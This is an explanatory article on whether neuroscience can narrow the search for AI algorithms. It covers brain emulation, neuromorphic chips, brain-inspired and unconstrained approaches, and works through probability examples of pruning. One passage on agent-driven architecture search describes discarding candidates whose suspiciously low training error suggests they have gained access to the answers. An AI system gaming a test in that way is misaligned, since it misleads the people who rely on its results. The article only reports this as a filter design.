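# Brain-inspired AI and unconstrained AI: can biology narrow the search for algorithms?

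## What counts as a brain-based route to AI, and what is the alternative?

Brain-based approaches to artificial intelligence (AI) take part of their design from what neuroscientists know about brains, but how much they take varies widely. Some researchers want to reproduce a particular brain, neuron by neuron, inside a computer. Others build chips whose circuits behave a little like nerve cells. Still others look only for the methods brains use to see, remember and plan, and write those methods as ordinary software. NeuroAI is the usual name for the field that applies neuroscience to AI research or AI to neuroscience. The alternative is unconstrained AI research, which keeps whatever performs well, whether or not a brain could do it.

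The two sides disagree about how to search for an algorithm that produces intelligence. The search space is the set of all designs that someone might try. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), all at the AI company DeepMind, start from the premise that this space is vast and that very few of the designs in it work. They conclude that it is worthwhile to study the human brain, the only proof so far that such an intelligence is possible. Some researchers go further and hold that facts about the brain can rule out most designs before anyone builds them. This is called "pruning" here. Their opponents reply that a design need not resemble a brain to work, and that the strongest AI systems of 2026 came from work that did not rule out designs this way.

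### An algorithm and the machine that runs it

An algorithm is a procedure for getting from an input to an output, and the same procedure can run on very different machines. The standard way of separating the procedure from the machine comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) illustrated it by describing a supermarket cash register at three levels.

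The top level, called computational, covers what the cash register does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, a refund should cancel a purchase, and the total should stay the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles. Only addition meets all these conditions. The middle level covers the algorithm and how the numbers it uses are written. With ordinary digits, the register can add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum exceeds nine, but Roman numerals would need a different procedure. The bottom level is the implementation, meaning the physical parts. A child with a pencil may use the same column-by-column method as the register's transistors.

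Marr called the three levels "coupled, but only loosely", and each side of the present dispute can cite half of that phrase. Hardware does provide some evidence about which algorithms are likely. In a brain, connections outnumber nerve cells by a factor of about ten thousand, because biological wiring grows easily in three dimensions. In the computers of Marr's day, connections were about as numerous as switching elements, and step-by-step methods often suited those machines better than parallel ones. But there is a wide choice at every level, and Marr advised "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons. This caution came partly from having published a theory of the cerebellum as a memory device for motor skills, and later seeing that even if the theory was right, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm.

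Critics have complained that Marr's scheme leaves the levels too separate. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) says that results at one level do not constrain the possibilities at any other. If that were strictly true, no fact about cells could rule out any algorithm. But neural networks make the separation harder to maintain because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, they blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The pattern of connections in such a network largely is the procedure, so a fact about wiring may also be a fact about the algorithm.

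### Four routes, from most biology to least

**Whole-brain emulation** copies the most from the brain. It aims to build a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain does, and for the same internal reasons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish this from simulation, which only has to match the outputs. They imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

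Brain emulation has three parts: recording the activity of living neurons, mapping the connectome (the neurons and the connections between them), and fitting a model to both, preferably one that controls a real or simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. A successful model would reproduce the animal's behaviour and predict neural activity that its builders had not used to fit it. The builders would not need to know what algorithm the brain runs, so emulation avoids the search for algorithms, rather than narrowing it, by copying an answer that already exists.

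**Neuromorphic hardware** copies general physical features of brains. An ordinary computer moves data between its memory and a separate processor. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes neuromorphic chips as keeping memory and computation in the same place and communicating by brief pulses called spikes, so a circuit is active only when a pulse reaches it. Their appeal is low power use. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) aim for a system with the size, speed and energy use that complex real-world tasks require. They accept that conventional engineering could achieve the same savings, but believe that using evolution's solutions would get there sooner. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026), which presents one of the larger designs, acknowledges that neuromorphic demonstrations still lag behind mainstream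 AI.

Using a neuromorphic chip does not require using the brain's algorithms. Engineers have run language models on Intel's Loihi 2 with as little as a tenth of the energy that graphics processors for small devices use, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026). Researchers have also used this type of chip for emulation research on the fruit fly, in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025). More efficient hardware reduces the energy needed for each trial, but it does not help researchers choose which algorithm to try.

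**Brain-inspired algorithms** copy how the brain solves a problem without copying its cells. Hassabis and colleagues place their approach at Marr's top two levels and contrast it with neuromorphic computing and the Blue Brain Project, an attempt to reverse-engineer neural circuits in detail. One of their examples is a game-playing program that stores past episodes and trains on them again later, an idea from theories of memory in the hippocampus. Success is harder to define on this route than on the other two, because engineers might have found the same method without studying the brain. The borrowed idea has to account for the program's performance, and studying the brain has to have led engineers to it sooner than they would have found it otherwise.

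**Unconstrained AI** does not have to copy the brain. It may still borrow from biology, and its networks have roots in neuroscience, but researchers judge a design only by how well it performs the task. This is the usual approach in the field. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* observes that most computer scientists do not have the brain foremost in mind.

### Neural networks, backpropagation and the transformer

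An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the function. Engineers usually arrange the units in layers, each feeding the next.

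The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as on-off logic devices. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that this was "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. The magazine also reports that matching the complexity of a single biological neuron takes five to eight layers of artificial units.

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, calculate that a network of N units has 2^(N×N) possible wiring patterns if each connection is either present or absent. Eight units already allow about 18 quintillion. Many of these patterns compute the same thing, so there are fewer distinct algorithms, but still too many patterns to test one at a time. Designers therefore choose an architecture, which determines in advance which connections can exist. A convolutional network, for example, applies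 the same feature detectors at every position in an image, on the assumption that a cat in the corner looks like a cat in the middle. An assumption like this, which makes a learning system more likely to reach some solutions than others, is called an inductive bias. Everyone who builds a network narrows the search space in some way, but people disagree about whether biology should guide the narrowing.

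Once the architecture is chosen, the weights still have to be set, and ResNet-50, a popular image network, has more than 23 million of them. To improve them, a training procedure has to work out how much each one contributed to a mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) compares it to deciding which moves won or lost a game of chess.

Backpropagation is the standard solution. It measures the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how a slight change in each weight would change the error, and then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. In a chain of two weights, 0.5 and then 3, with the fixed function left out, an input of 2 becomes 1 after the first weight and 3 after the second. If the right answer is 5 and the error is half the square of the difference, the error's slope at the output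 is 3 − 5 = −2. The slope for the second weight is −2 times the signal that reached it, or −2 × 1 = −2. The first weight affects the output through the second, so its slope is −2 times the second weight times the input, or −2 × 3 × 2 = −12. Moving each weight against its slope, by a hundredth of the slope's size, gives 0.62 and 3.02 and raises the output from 3 to about 3.74. Many repetitions bring it close to 5.

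The correction to the first weight used the exact value of the second, which software can look up. Connections in the brain generally carry signals only one way, and neuroscientists have no evidence of the matching return path that the calculation needs. This is one of several reasons Etter calls backpropagation "famously biologically implausible", while also describing it as the state of the art for training.

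The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is an architecture for sequences such as text. Software first cuts the text into short pieces, called tokens, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Every layer then performs two operations. The first, attention, computes three new lists from each token's list, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the match scores into proportions that sum to one, and blends the values in those proportions. A trained model can give "glass" a large share when it updates the list for "it" in "Anna dropped the glass because it was wet". The second operation passes each token's list separately through a small ordinary network. After many layers, the model produces a probability for every possible next token.

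Large language models are neural networks, mostly transformers, that learn from huge amounts of text to predict a next or missing word. They are trained by backpropagation, and the training is long and expensive. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a trained model does not update its weights, whereas people and animals keep learning all their lives.

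### What makes each side a research programme

No single experiment will settle whether AI should follow the brain, because each side can keep its position after a failure. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos addressed this problem by judging research programmes over time instead of testing isolated theories. A programme has a hard core of commitments that its members do not test, surrounded by a belt of working hypotheses that they do. In an example from Doerig and colleagues, when planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. A programme is progressive while it yields new predictions and some of them come true, and it degenerates when its members mostly keep confirming much the same ideas.

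The central claim of the brain-based side is that understanding brains speeds up AI. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) base their case for investing in basic NeuroAI research on this claim in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper with 27 signatories. Hassabis and colleagues argue that if an algorithm performs below expectations but turns out to be central to how the brain works, engineers should redouble their efforts on it. The claim should be judged by the methods that neuroscience provided before engineers had them and the dead ends it identified in advance. Parallels that somebody notices only after an engineering success count for much less.

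Unconstrained AI rests on fewer core assumptions than the brain-based route, and its researchers judge methods by performance. They change the architecture, the data or the scale and keep what raises the score. Its track record consists of these scores, so it is easy to audit, though a benchmark can fail to measure the ability it is meant to test.

Many researchers take a position between these two. Hassabis and colleagues call biological plausibility, the degree to which an algorithm could run in real neural tissue, "a guide, not a strict requirement". On that view, the brain is a source of ideas, and researchers can still use methods that no brain could run. Using the brain to rule out algorithms is a much stronger proposal and needs a separate defence.

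### Three disputes

Biology can narrow the search for the brain's own algorithm, because a candidate that conflicts with known facts about the brain cannot be the one it uses. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) gives examples of facts that might rule out candidates: spikes use energy, and a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, which limits how a group of neurons can represent a given set of variables. But an algorithm the brain does not use may still work in a machine. In 1976 Marr and Poggio proposed a method for matching the images from two eyes, and experiments on human perception later convinced them that the brain does not use it. Those experiments narrowed the search for the brain's method but did not show that the 1976 method would fail in a machine.

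If working AI designs are as rare as Hassabis and colleagues supposed in 2017, trial and error looks hopeless without a guide. If they are fairly common, limiting the search to biologically inspired designs saves little effort and may exclude good ones. Arguments based on the brain's uniqueness also don't easily show which of its features matter. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. But every agreed example is also made of living cells, which few people would consider a requirement.

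How long a brain-based route would take depends heavily on the route. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that a human brain will eventually be emulated, and puts this a few decades away. Researchers who want only the brain's methods can leave most of its neurons unmapped, so they might finish far sooner. But they can't estimate how much work remains by counting the neurons still to map, and they have no comparable measure.

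## How could facts about the brain narrow the search for an algorithm?

The argument for pruning has five premises:

1. The space of possible designs is vast.
2. Very few of the designs in it would produce general intelligence.
3. The brain runs one of those few.
4. Neuroscientists can establish facts about how the brain works.
5. Comparing a design with those facts is much cheaper than building and testing it.

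If all five premises are true, researchers can discard candidate algorithms that conflict with what they know about the brain and spend their money on building the rest. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise or the third. People disagree about the other three, and about whether the discarded algorithms would have failed.

### How rare are working designs?

Hassabis and colleagues offered the second premise as a judgement, without trying to measure it. Hole and Ahmad (2021), in *A thousand brains*, inferred it from history. Six decades of research had brought only limited progress towards general AI, so they concluded that few lines of investigation lead there. That inference would no longer hold if progress has sped up since the summer of 2021, when they were writing.

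Real, Liang and colleagues at Google (2020) measured how rare good programs are in a much simpler setting. In *AutoML-Zero*, they had a computer assemble machine-learning programs from 65 basic mathematical operations, leaving out derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers. When the computer assembled programs at random, good ones could be as rare as one in a trillion, even for a trivial task.

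That figure supports the premise, but the same experiment also shows that a search can succeed in a very sparse space. Real and colleagues replaced random assembly with an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs, picks a few at random, copies the best of them, usually with a small random change, and deletes the oldest program. Starting from empty programs, it arrived at small neural networks that learn by backpropagation, without using any facts about brains. This kind of search can work when a small change to a mediocre program sometimes improves it. Pruning would help most in a space where programs that are close to a good design score no better than bad ones, because the scores there can't guide the search.

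How rare good algorithms are also depends on how researchers define the search space. Most automated searches combine components that experts have already designed. According to Real and colleagues, these spaces are so dense with good solutions that advanced search methods often do only slightly better than random choice. Neither result measures the rarity of algorithms for general intelligence, which is a far harder target than classifying small images.

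### Hints, guides and strict requirements

People who want to use facts about the brain to guide the search for algorithms disagree about what to do with a design that conflicts with those facts. On the strict view, the conflict is enough to reject the design. On the milder view, it lowers the design's priority, so researchers put more effort into designs that fit the brain but can return to the others.

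Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, made a mild claim about how the brain narrows the search, though it can sound like a strict one. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) argued that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle to general AI, leaving the problem of finding the right algorithms. Neuroscientists had evidence that the brain uses temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Temporal-difference learning corrects each prediction of reward using the next prediction instead of waiting for the reward itself. Legg called this evidence a good hint that reinforcement learning could be an important part of a working design, although many people had told Legg that it had nothing to do with general AI. As such hints accumulate, Legg wrote, "the space in which a working design is known to exist contracts exponentially".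 If each hint halves the space, ten hints shrink it about a thousandfold and twenty about a millionfold.

The words "known to exist" limit Legg's claim to the region where researchers can be sure there is something to find, and leave open what lies outside it. Legg expected machine-learning methods to fill the role of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, because it seemed too poorly understood for its researchers to help AI designers much for at least five years. Even the best hint from biology was incomplete, because the evidence pointed to three different variants of temporal-difference learning at once. In the abstract of a talk the following March, the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), Legg promised only "useful design insights".

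Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, has also consistently taken the mild view. In The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an article based on an interview, he said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He wanted to copy the brain's algorithms, not its neurons and chemicals, and expected to implement those algorithms differently because silicon does not share all the brain's constraints. Two years later, Hassabis, Brooks, Dennis Bray and Amnon Shashua each wrote a short comment for *Nature*. Hassabis wrote that neuroscience could inspire new algorithms, and could support existing ones by showing that the brain uses something similar.

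Hassabis and colleagues repeated both points in 2017 and treated them as advice about where to put resources. Inspiration from the brain adds algorithms to the list of candidates, and supporting evidence moves a candidate up the list, but neither removes one. Consistent with this, they described biological plausibility as a guide, not a strict requirement, and added that, for an engineer, "what works is ultimately all that matters".

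By 2026 Hassabis was using the brain mainly to define the goal. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) still treats the brain as the only proof that general intelligence is possible, and concludes that a general AI must match everything the brain can do. But Hassabis also had "no doubt" that foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current AI products, would form the backbone of such a system. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said that how well transformers handled language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years.

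Dileep George worked with Jeff Hawkins on a theory of the cortex before leading research at the company Vicarious. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) conclude from the No Free Lunch theorem that no single algorithm can learn efficiently on every problem. A learner is efficient when its inductive biases, the assumptions built into it, suit its problems. More assumptions make learning easier but reduce the number of problems the learner can handle. The brain is proof that at least one set of assumptions strikes a good balance, so studying the brain should speed up the search for that set.

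George and colleagues admit that it is unclear which of neuroscience's many findings matter. Some may reflect only the material that brains are made of, or a limit on how much of it an animal can carry. They therefore propose filtering the findings before using them to narrow the search for algorithms, a method they call triangulation. When researchers observe a property of the brain, they ask whether it matches some regularity in the world and whether it would make learning or inference more efficient in a computer. For example, some columns of cells in the visual cortex mainly represent patches of surface, while the areas between them mainly represent contours. George and colleagues connect this to the smoothness of natural signals and to a program that models contours and surfaces separately. A property that passes both tests goes into a working model, which has to solve real problems.

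George now directs AI research at Astera, an organisation that has committed over $1 billion to brain-inspired AI over a decade. The argument for this spending is more about widening the search for algorithms than narrowing it. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, argues that companies have concentrated on scaling up transformers and left "vast parts of the solution space unexplored", and that biology can lead researchers into those parts. Researchers can accept this argument without rejecting transformers.

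### Hawkins and the strict version

Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later the research company Numenta, holds the strict version of this view. In The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014), he said that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might prove extremely valuable but was "not a brain theory". He expected it to be another dead end because it refined old methods based on an oversimplified picture of the neuron.

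Hole and Ahmad, the second of whom worked at Numenta, turned this view into a rule. Until researchers deeply understand the nature of intelligence, they write, "we treat biological plausibility and neuroscience constraints as strict requirements". They list six properties of the neocortex, the part of the brain they associate most closely with intelligence:

- Only a small percentage of its cells are active at any moment.
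- Its neurons are far more complicated than the units of an artificial network.
- It stores knowledge in reference frames, which record where features lie on an object.
- It learns continuously.
- It moves the body's sensors to test its predictions.
- It runs essentially the same algorithm in every region.

They report Hawkins's conclusion that existing AI techniques cannot lead to general AI because they lack necessary biological properties.

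Hole and Ahmad also reject mixing biological methods with others. They accept that such mixtures are possible, but they fear that the non-biological parts would draw researchers into approaches that ultimately fail. That fear makes sense only if working designs are very rare and researchers can't tell early that an approach is failing.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed the opposite procedure in a talk quoted by The Register. He said researchers should start with systems that work, make them more like the brain one step at a time, and see which steps help. "There's not much point in making things work worse," he said. Researchers would take ideas for changes from the brain and judge them by performance, much as the evolutionary search in *AutoML-Zero* judges its candidates. Hawkins objected that systems built on existing methods would never become general enough. If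 he is right, Hinton's procedure could keep improving a system with no route to general intelligence, but if he is wrong, the strict rule would stop researchers from improving systems that have one.

### "The brain does not do this" and "this will not work"

Evidence that the brain does not use a method, like the evidence against Marr and Poggio's, does not show that the method would fail in a machine. To conclude that, we would also have to assume that any working design must match the brain in the respect where the method differs from it.

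Shashua, a computer scientist who co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gave reasons to doubt that premise in the 2012 comments alongside Brooks and Hassabis. Signals travel 100,000 to a million times more slowly in the brain than in a processor, and the brain compensates by doing many things in parallel. A computer can use brute force instead. The chess machine Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million moves a second, far more than any grandmaster can. Mobileye's pedestrian detector learned from millions of pictures, far more than a person needs, but a computer can store them all. Shashua described statistical learning of this kind as "at odds with available data on how the brain works", so a strict biological test would have counted against it.

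Even supporters of the strict version accept part of this. Hole and Ahmad attribute the brain's limits to slow circuits, limited energy and the skull's small volume, and they note that machines have faster circuits, more energy and almost unlimited memory. Some features of the brain could therefore be ways of coping with limits that machines do not have. George and colleagues similarly argue that a frog's fly-catching circuits evolved together with its senses, and that reverse-engineering them might reveal only a clever solution to that one task. They put more trust in the neocortex because it has a fairly uniform structure and serves many purposes.

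Bray, a physiologist, argued that people who want ever more intelligent machines should use copper and silicon, while people who want to reproduce the human brain will need other materials and designs. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence" and not re-creating human biology. If there are several routes, a fact about one of them is weak evidence about the others unless something about the problem requires them all to share it.

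Triangulation is an attempt to identify such cases. If a property of the brain matches how the physical world is organised and also makes learning more efficient in a computer, there is some reason to expect it in other systems that have to cope with the same world. But most of the support then comes from the explanation of why the property helps. Engineers who had worked that out independently would have the same reason to use the property, and the brain's contribution would be to draw their attention to it.

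The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a different problem, with the facts themselves. Since the 1940s, researchers have described the brain as a kind of computer, and others have then built computers modelled on that description. Brooks calls this back-and-forth an intellectual cul-de-sac, and here he disagrees sharply with Hassabis. If Brooks is right, a program may match "the brain's algorithm" partly because the same people's ideas shaped both.

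### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are a billion candidate designs, of which 1,000 work, and researchers know 20 independent facts about the brain. Each fact is consistent with 95 percent of the working designs and 50 percent of the rest. The researchers discard any design that conflicts with even one fact.

The first fact leaves 950 working designs and about 500 million failing ones. After all 20 facts, about 358 working designs remain (1,000 × 0.95²⁰), along with about 954 failing ones (roughly a billion × 0.5²⁰). The working share has risen from one in a million to about 27 percent, so researchers choosing at random would have to build about four designs to find one that works, instead of about a million.

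Now suppose that each fact is consistent with only 60 percent of the working designs. The expected number of working designs left is 1,000 × 0.6²⁰, or about 0.04, alongside the same 954 failing designs. The researchers have probably discarded every working design, and they couldn't tell this from the pruning alone.

Call the two pass rates p, for working designs, and q, for failing ones. If W designs work at the start and researchers apply n independent facts, then:

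odds that a surviving design works = starting odds × (p/q)ⁿ

working designs left = W × pⁿ

Applying a fact therefore multiplies the odds that a surviving design works by p/q, the ratio of the two pass rates, but it can also reject working designs. In the first case the ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and twenty such facts multiply the odds by about 376,000. In the second case it is 1.2, and twenty facts multiply them by only 38. If the two rates are equal, applying the fact is no better than discarding designs at random, and if p is lower than q, the surviving designs are less likely to work than the original set. A fact that nearly every design satisfies, such as "the system stores information", has both rates near 100 percent and barely changes the odds.

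Defenders of the strict version have a good reply to the second case, which is that the brain's own algorithm is consistent with every true fact about the brain and so is never ruled out. If it is one of the billion candidates, the researchers end up with at least one working design among about 955, which is still a thousand times better than where they started. This is the guarantee in Legg's phrase about where a working design is known to exist. But it holds only if the facts are right, the brain's algorithm is on the list, and that algorithm works on the available hardware. Researchers can only list designs they can describe, and nobody has yet described the brain's algorithm in full.

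Under the mild version of the rule, a conflict with a fact multiplies the odds that a design works by (1 − p)/(1 − q). With the first set of numbers that factor is 0.05/0.5, which cuts the odds to a tenth. With the second set it is 0.4/0.5, which cuts them by only a fifth. Under the strict rule, both factors are zero. In the first case, about 377 working designs conflict with exactly one of the 20 facts, more than the 358 that conflict with none. Researchers following the strict rule would discard all 377. Under the mild rule, they would first try the designs with no conflicts and then those with one, of which about 2 percent work.

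The value of p is the hardest number to find. Every fact about the brain is true of the brain, so studying the brain alone can't show how often such facts are also true of other working designs. Estimating p requires working designs that people found in some other way. The obvious sample is AI systems that nobody selected for their likeness to the brain.

### When the facts overlap

The example assumes that the facts are independent, so knowing whether a design fits one doesn't help researchers predict whether it fits another. Facts about a single organ are unlikely to be independent. Hole and Ahmad list both that the neocortex moves the body's sensors to learn about the world and that it maps those movements to locations in its reference frames. A program with no sensors to move will probably fit neither fact.

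Suppose that the 20 facts fall into five groups of four, and that a design which fits one fact in a group always fits the other three. The researchers then really have five independent facts:

| Facts applied | Pass rates, working and failing | Working designs left | Failing designs left | Working share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | about 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| 20 independent | 95% and 50% | 358 | 954 | 27% |
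| 20 that amount to 5 | 95% and 50% | 774 | 31 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 20 independent | 60% and 50% | 0.04 | 954 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 20 that amount to 5 | 60% and 50% | 78 | 31 million | 1 in 400,000 |

This overlap reduces both the benefit and the damage. Researchers who count all 20 facts as separate will greatly overestimate how far they have narrowed the search. To apply the rule correctly, they would have to recalculate both pass rates for each new fact, using only the designs that passed the earlier ones.

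Overlap can also change which working designs disappear. Imagine that 950 of the 1,000 working designs resemble the brain in every respect on the list, and the other 50 form a family that suits silicon and differs from the brain in all of them. Each fact still has a pass rate of 95 percent. Applying all 20 facts removes only 50 working designs, but those 50 are the entire family. Engineers would lose a lot if that family contained the designs that were cheapest to build or easiest to improve.

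### What checking costs, and other ways to prune

The fifth premise is that checking a design takes less work than building it. Suppose researchers pick designs at random, check each against the facts one at a time, and stop at the first conflict. In the example's favourable case, they would go through about 2.8 million designs, at roughly two checks each, and build about four of them to find one that works. They would do about 5.6 million checks in place of a million builds, so pruning saves work only if a check takes less than about 18 percent of the work of a build.

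Large language models easily pass this test because they are so expensive to train, but small programs may not. Real and colleagues tested 2,000 to 10,000 candidate programs per second on each processor core, and no neuroscientist could compare programs with the brain that quickly.

AI agents have also made it easier to test designs of moderate size. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, reports that two language-model agents ran 10,469 experiments in 27 days, looking for systems that detect collisions in dashcam video. They found a combination of components that no human had proposed. The agents also chose which designs to test, and after 50 experiments their best design scored 0.985 on a measure of detection accuracy that runs up to 1, compared with 0.965 for random search. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model picks a starting design and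 defines a space of designs around it, which a conventional search then explores. Both methods narrow the search using what language models have learned from human writing, including writing about earlier AI systems.

Another way to prune the search is to start testing a design and stop early if it does badly. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a system that ran about 100 experiments overnight on a small language-model task. It abandoned 54 percent of them after using an average of 38 percent of their budget, which let it run 1.35 times as many experiments an hour. An early score measures the design's own performance, so it does not depend on any assumption about brains. But the score can mislead when a design improves late or does well at small scale but badly at large scale.

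Filters unrelated to biology can also reject good designs. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes a search in which AI agents propose new architectures and test them against an existing one. If a candidate's training error falls more than 10 percent below that baseline, the system immediately discards it, on the assumption that the candidate has gained access to the answers. That assumption is probably right most of the time, but the system would also discard a real breakthrough of that size.

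The most successful filters of this kind learn from examples. Hassabis explains in Hassabis and Manyika that an average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to try. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned which shapes are plausible from about 150,000 structures that biologists had already worked out, and then searched only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. With that many solved cases, a program can learn which features folded proteins share and which belong to only a few. Researchers who want to know what all general intelligences have in common have far fewer examples, and most of what they know comes from the human brain and its close relatives.

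## Which facts about the brain constrain its algorithms?

The pruning argument depends on facts about how the brain works. Neuroscientists know an enormous number of these, from the proteins in the brain's membranes to the shapes of its cells and the rhythms in which those cells fire, but many may have no bearing on its algorithms. James Whittington of Oxford and William Dorrell of University College London tried to identify the relevant ones in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (January 2026). They argue that running in a brain strongly shapes the brain's algorithms, but that surprisingly few biological details account for this.

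Whittington and Dorrell distinguish details that constrain the algorithm from details that serve it, using a computer as an example. Chip makers dope silicon, adding traces of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. Chips wouldn't work without doping, but doping doesn't limit which programs they can run, so studying it won't reveal which program is running. Finite memory does constrain the program, because a program that needs more memory than the computer has can't run on it.

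A detail can be vital to the brain without narrowing the search for its algorithms. For example, neurons have several overlapping kinds of ion channel, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. This redundancy keeps a neuron's electrical behaviour steady when the temperature changes. That would help whichever algorithm the brain used, so it doesn't rule any out.

The main evidence that few biological details constrain the algorithm is that some very simple models predict the activity of individual neurons. Examples include the temporal-difference model of dopamine neurons and a model of the sense of direction in which a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the animal turns. These models treat each neuron as a point with weighted connections and leave out ion channels, dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs) and glia (the brain's non-neuronal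 cells). Artificial networks that learn to track their own position also develop circuits like those in flies and mammals, although they leave out the same details.

### Energy, negative numbers and wire

Whittington and Dorrell's account relies mainly on three facts about the brain: neurons can't fire at negative rates, activity and strong connections use energy, and long wires take up space. Each removes some freedom that a neural network would otherwise have.

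The chain of two weights that illustrated backpropagation shows how energy does this. Its weights were 0.5 and 3, but any two weights whose product is 1.5 would turn the same input into the same output. Suppose a connection uses energy in proportion to the square of its strength. Then 0.5 and 3 use 0.25 + 9 = 9.25 units, while two weights of about 1.22 each use only 3, and no other positive pair with the same product uses so little.

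Neurons use energy to fire and can't fire at negative rates, and together these constraints affect what each neuron represents. Suppose two neurons must represent two unrelated variables, x and y, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each neuron could represent one variable, or they could mix the variables, with one neuron following (x + y)/√2 and the other (x − y)/√2. Another part of the brain could recover x and y equally well from either code, and if negative rates were possible, both codes would use the same energy.

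Firing rates can't be negative, so each neuron needs a background rate high enough to keep its rate from falling below zero. A neuron that follows x alone needs a background rate of 1. A neuron that follows the mixture (x + y)/√2 needs about 1.41, because the mixture falls to −1.41 when both variables are at their lowest. If energy use grows with the square of the firing rate, the two neurons use 2.67 units on average with separate variables and 4.67 with mixed ones. The code that uses the least energy has one variable per neuron, which may explain why neuroscientists find such specialised cells.

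This result also depends on the task. If x and y were never both extreme at once, so that their sizes never added up to more than 1, the mixed code would need a background rate of only 0.71 and would be more efficient. Whittington and Dorrell use this kind of dependence to explain when grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are, distort their maps towards rewards.

These two constraints would not rule out many artificial neural networks, because many already use units that can't output negative numbers, and engineers often penalize large weights during training.

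The need to keep wires short is a more distinctive constraint. In an ordinary artificial network, swapping two units along with all their connections changes nothing, but in a brain it could make the wires much longer. When researchers add a penalty for long wires to artificial vision networks, the units form maps like those on the surface of the visual cortex.

But a real constraint on the brain can also exclude designs that would work better. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, trained a network with the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain on simple visual tasks by adjusting connection strengths and thresholds. When they shuffled connections only among pairs of neurons about equally far apart, the network did slightly worse than with the real wiring. When they let connections run anywhere,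 it did better, telling circles from stars about 70 percent of the time instead of 64 percent. It stayed ahead even after they cut the random wiring back to the fly's total length, because it still had more long connections. The fly's wiring was best only among networks with the same mix of short and long connections, and engineers who can use more long ones have no reason to copy that mix.

### When energy cost determines the algorithm

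Whittington and Dorrell also describe a case in which energy determines the algorithm itself. The task is a variant of "exclusive or" (XOR), a classic problem in which a network has to report whether two coordinates, x and y, have the same sign. In this "twisted" version, from Devon Jarvis and colleagues, a third coordinate, z, also reveals the answer. The size of z, Δ, determines the strength of this clue.

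| x | y | z | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Δ | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | Δ | 1 |

A network with one layer of units between input and output can solve this in two ways. It can ignore x and y and read the answer from z, using one unit for positive values and one for negative values. Or it can use four units, each of which responds to only one of the four points. If Δ is small, reading z takes large weights to amplify a weak signal. Whittington and Dorrell take the sum of the squared weights as the energy cost and work out the cheapest version of each solution:

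cost of reading z = 4/Δ

cost of one unit per point = 8/√(2 + Δ²)

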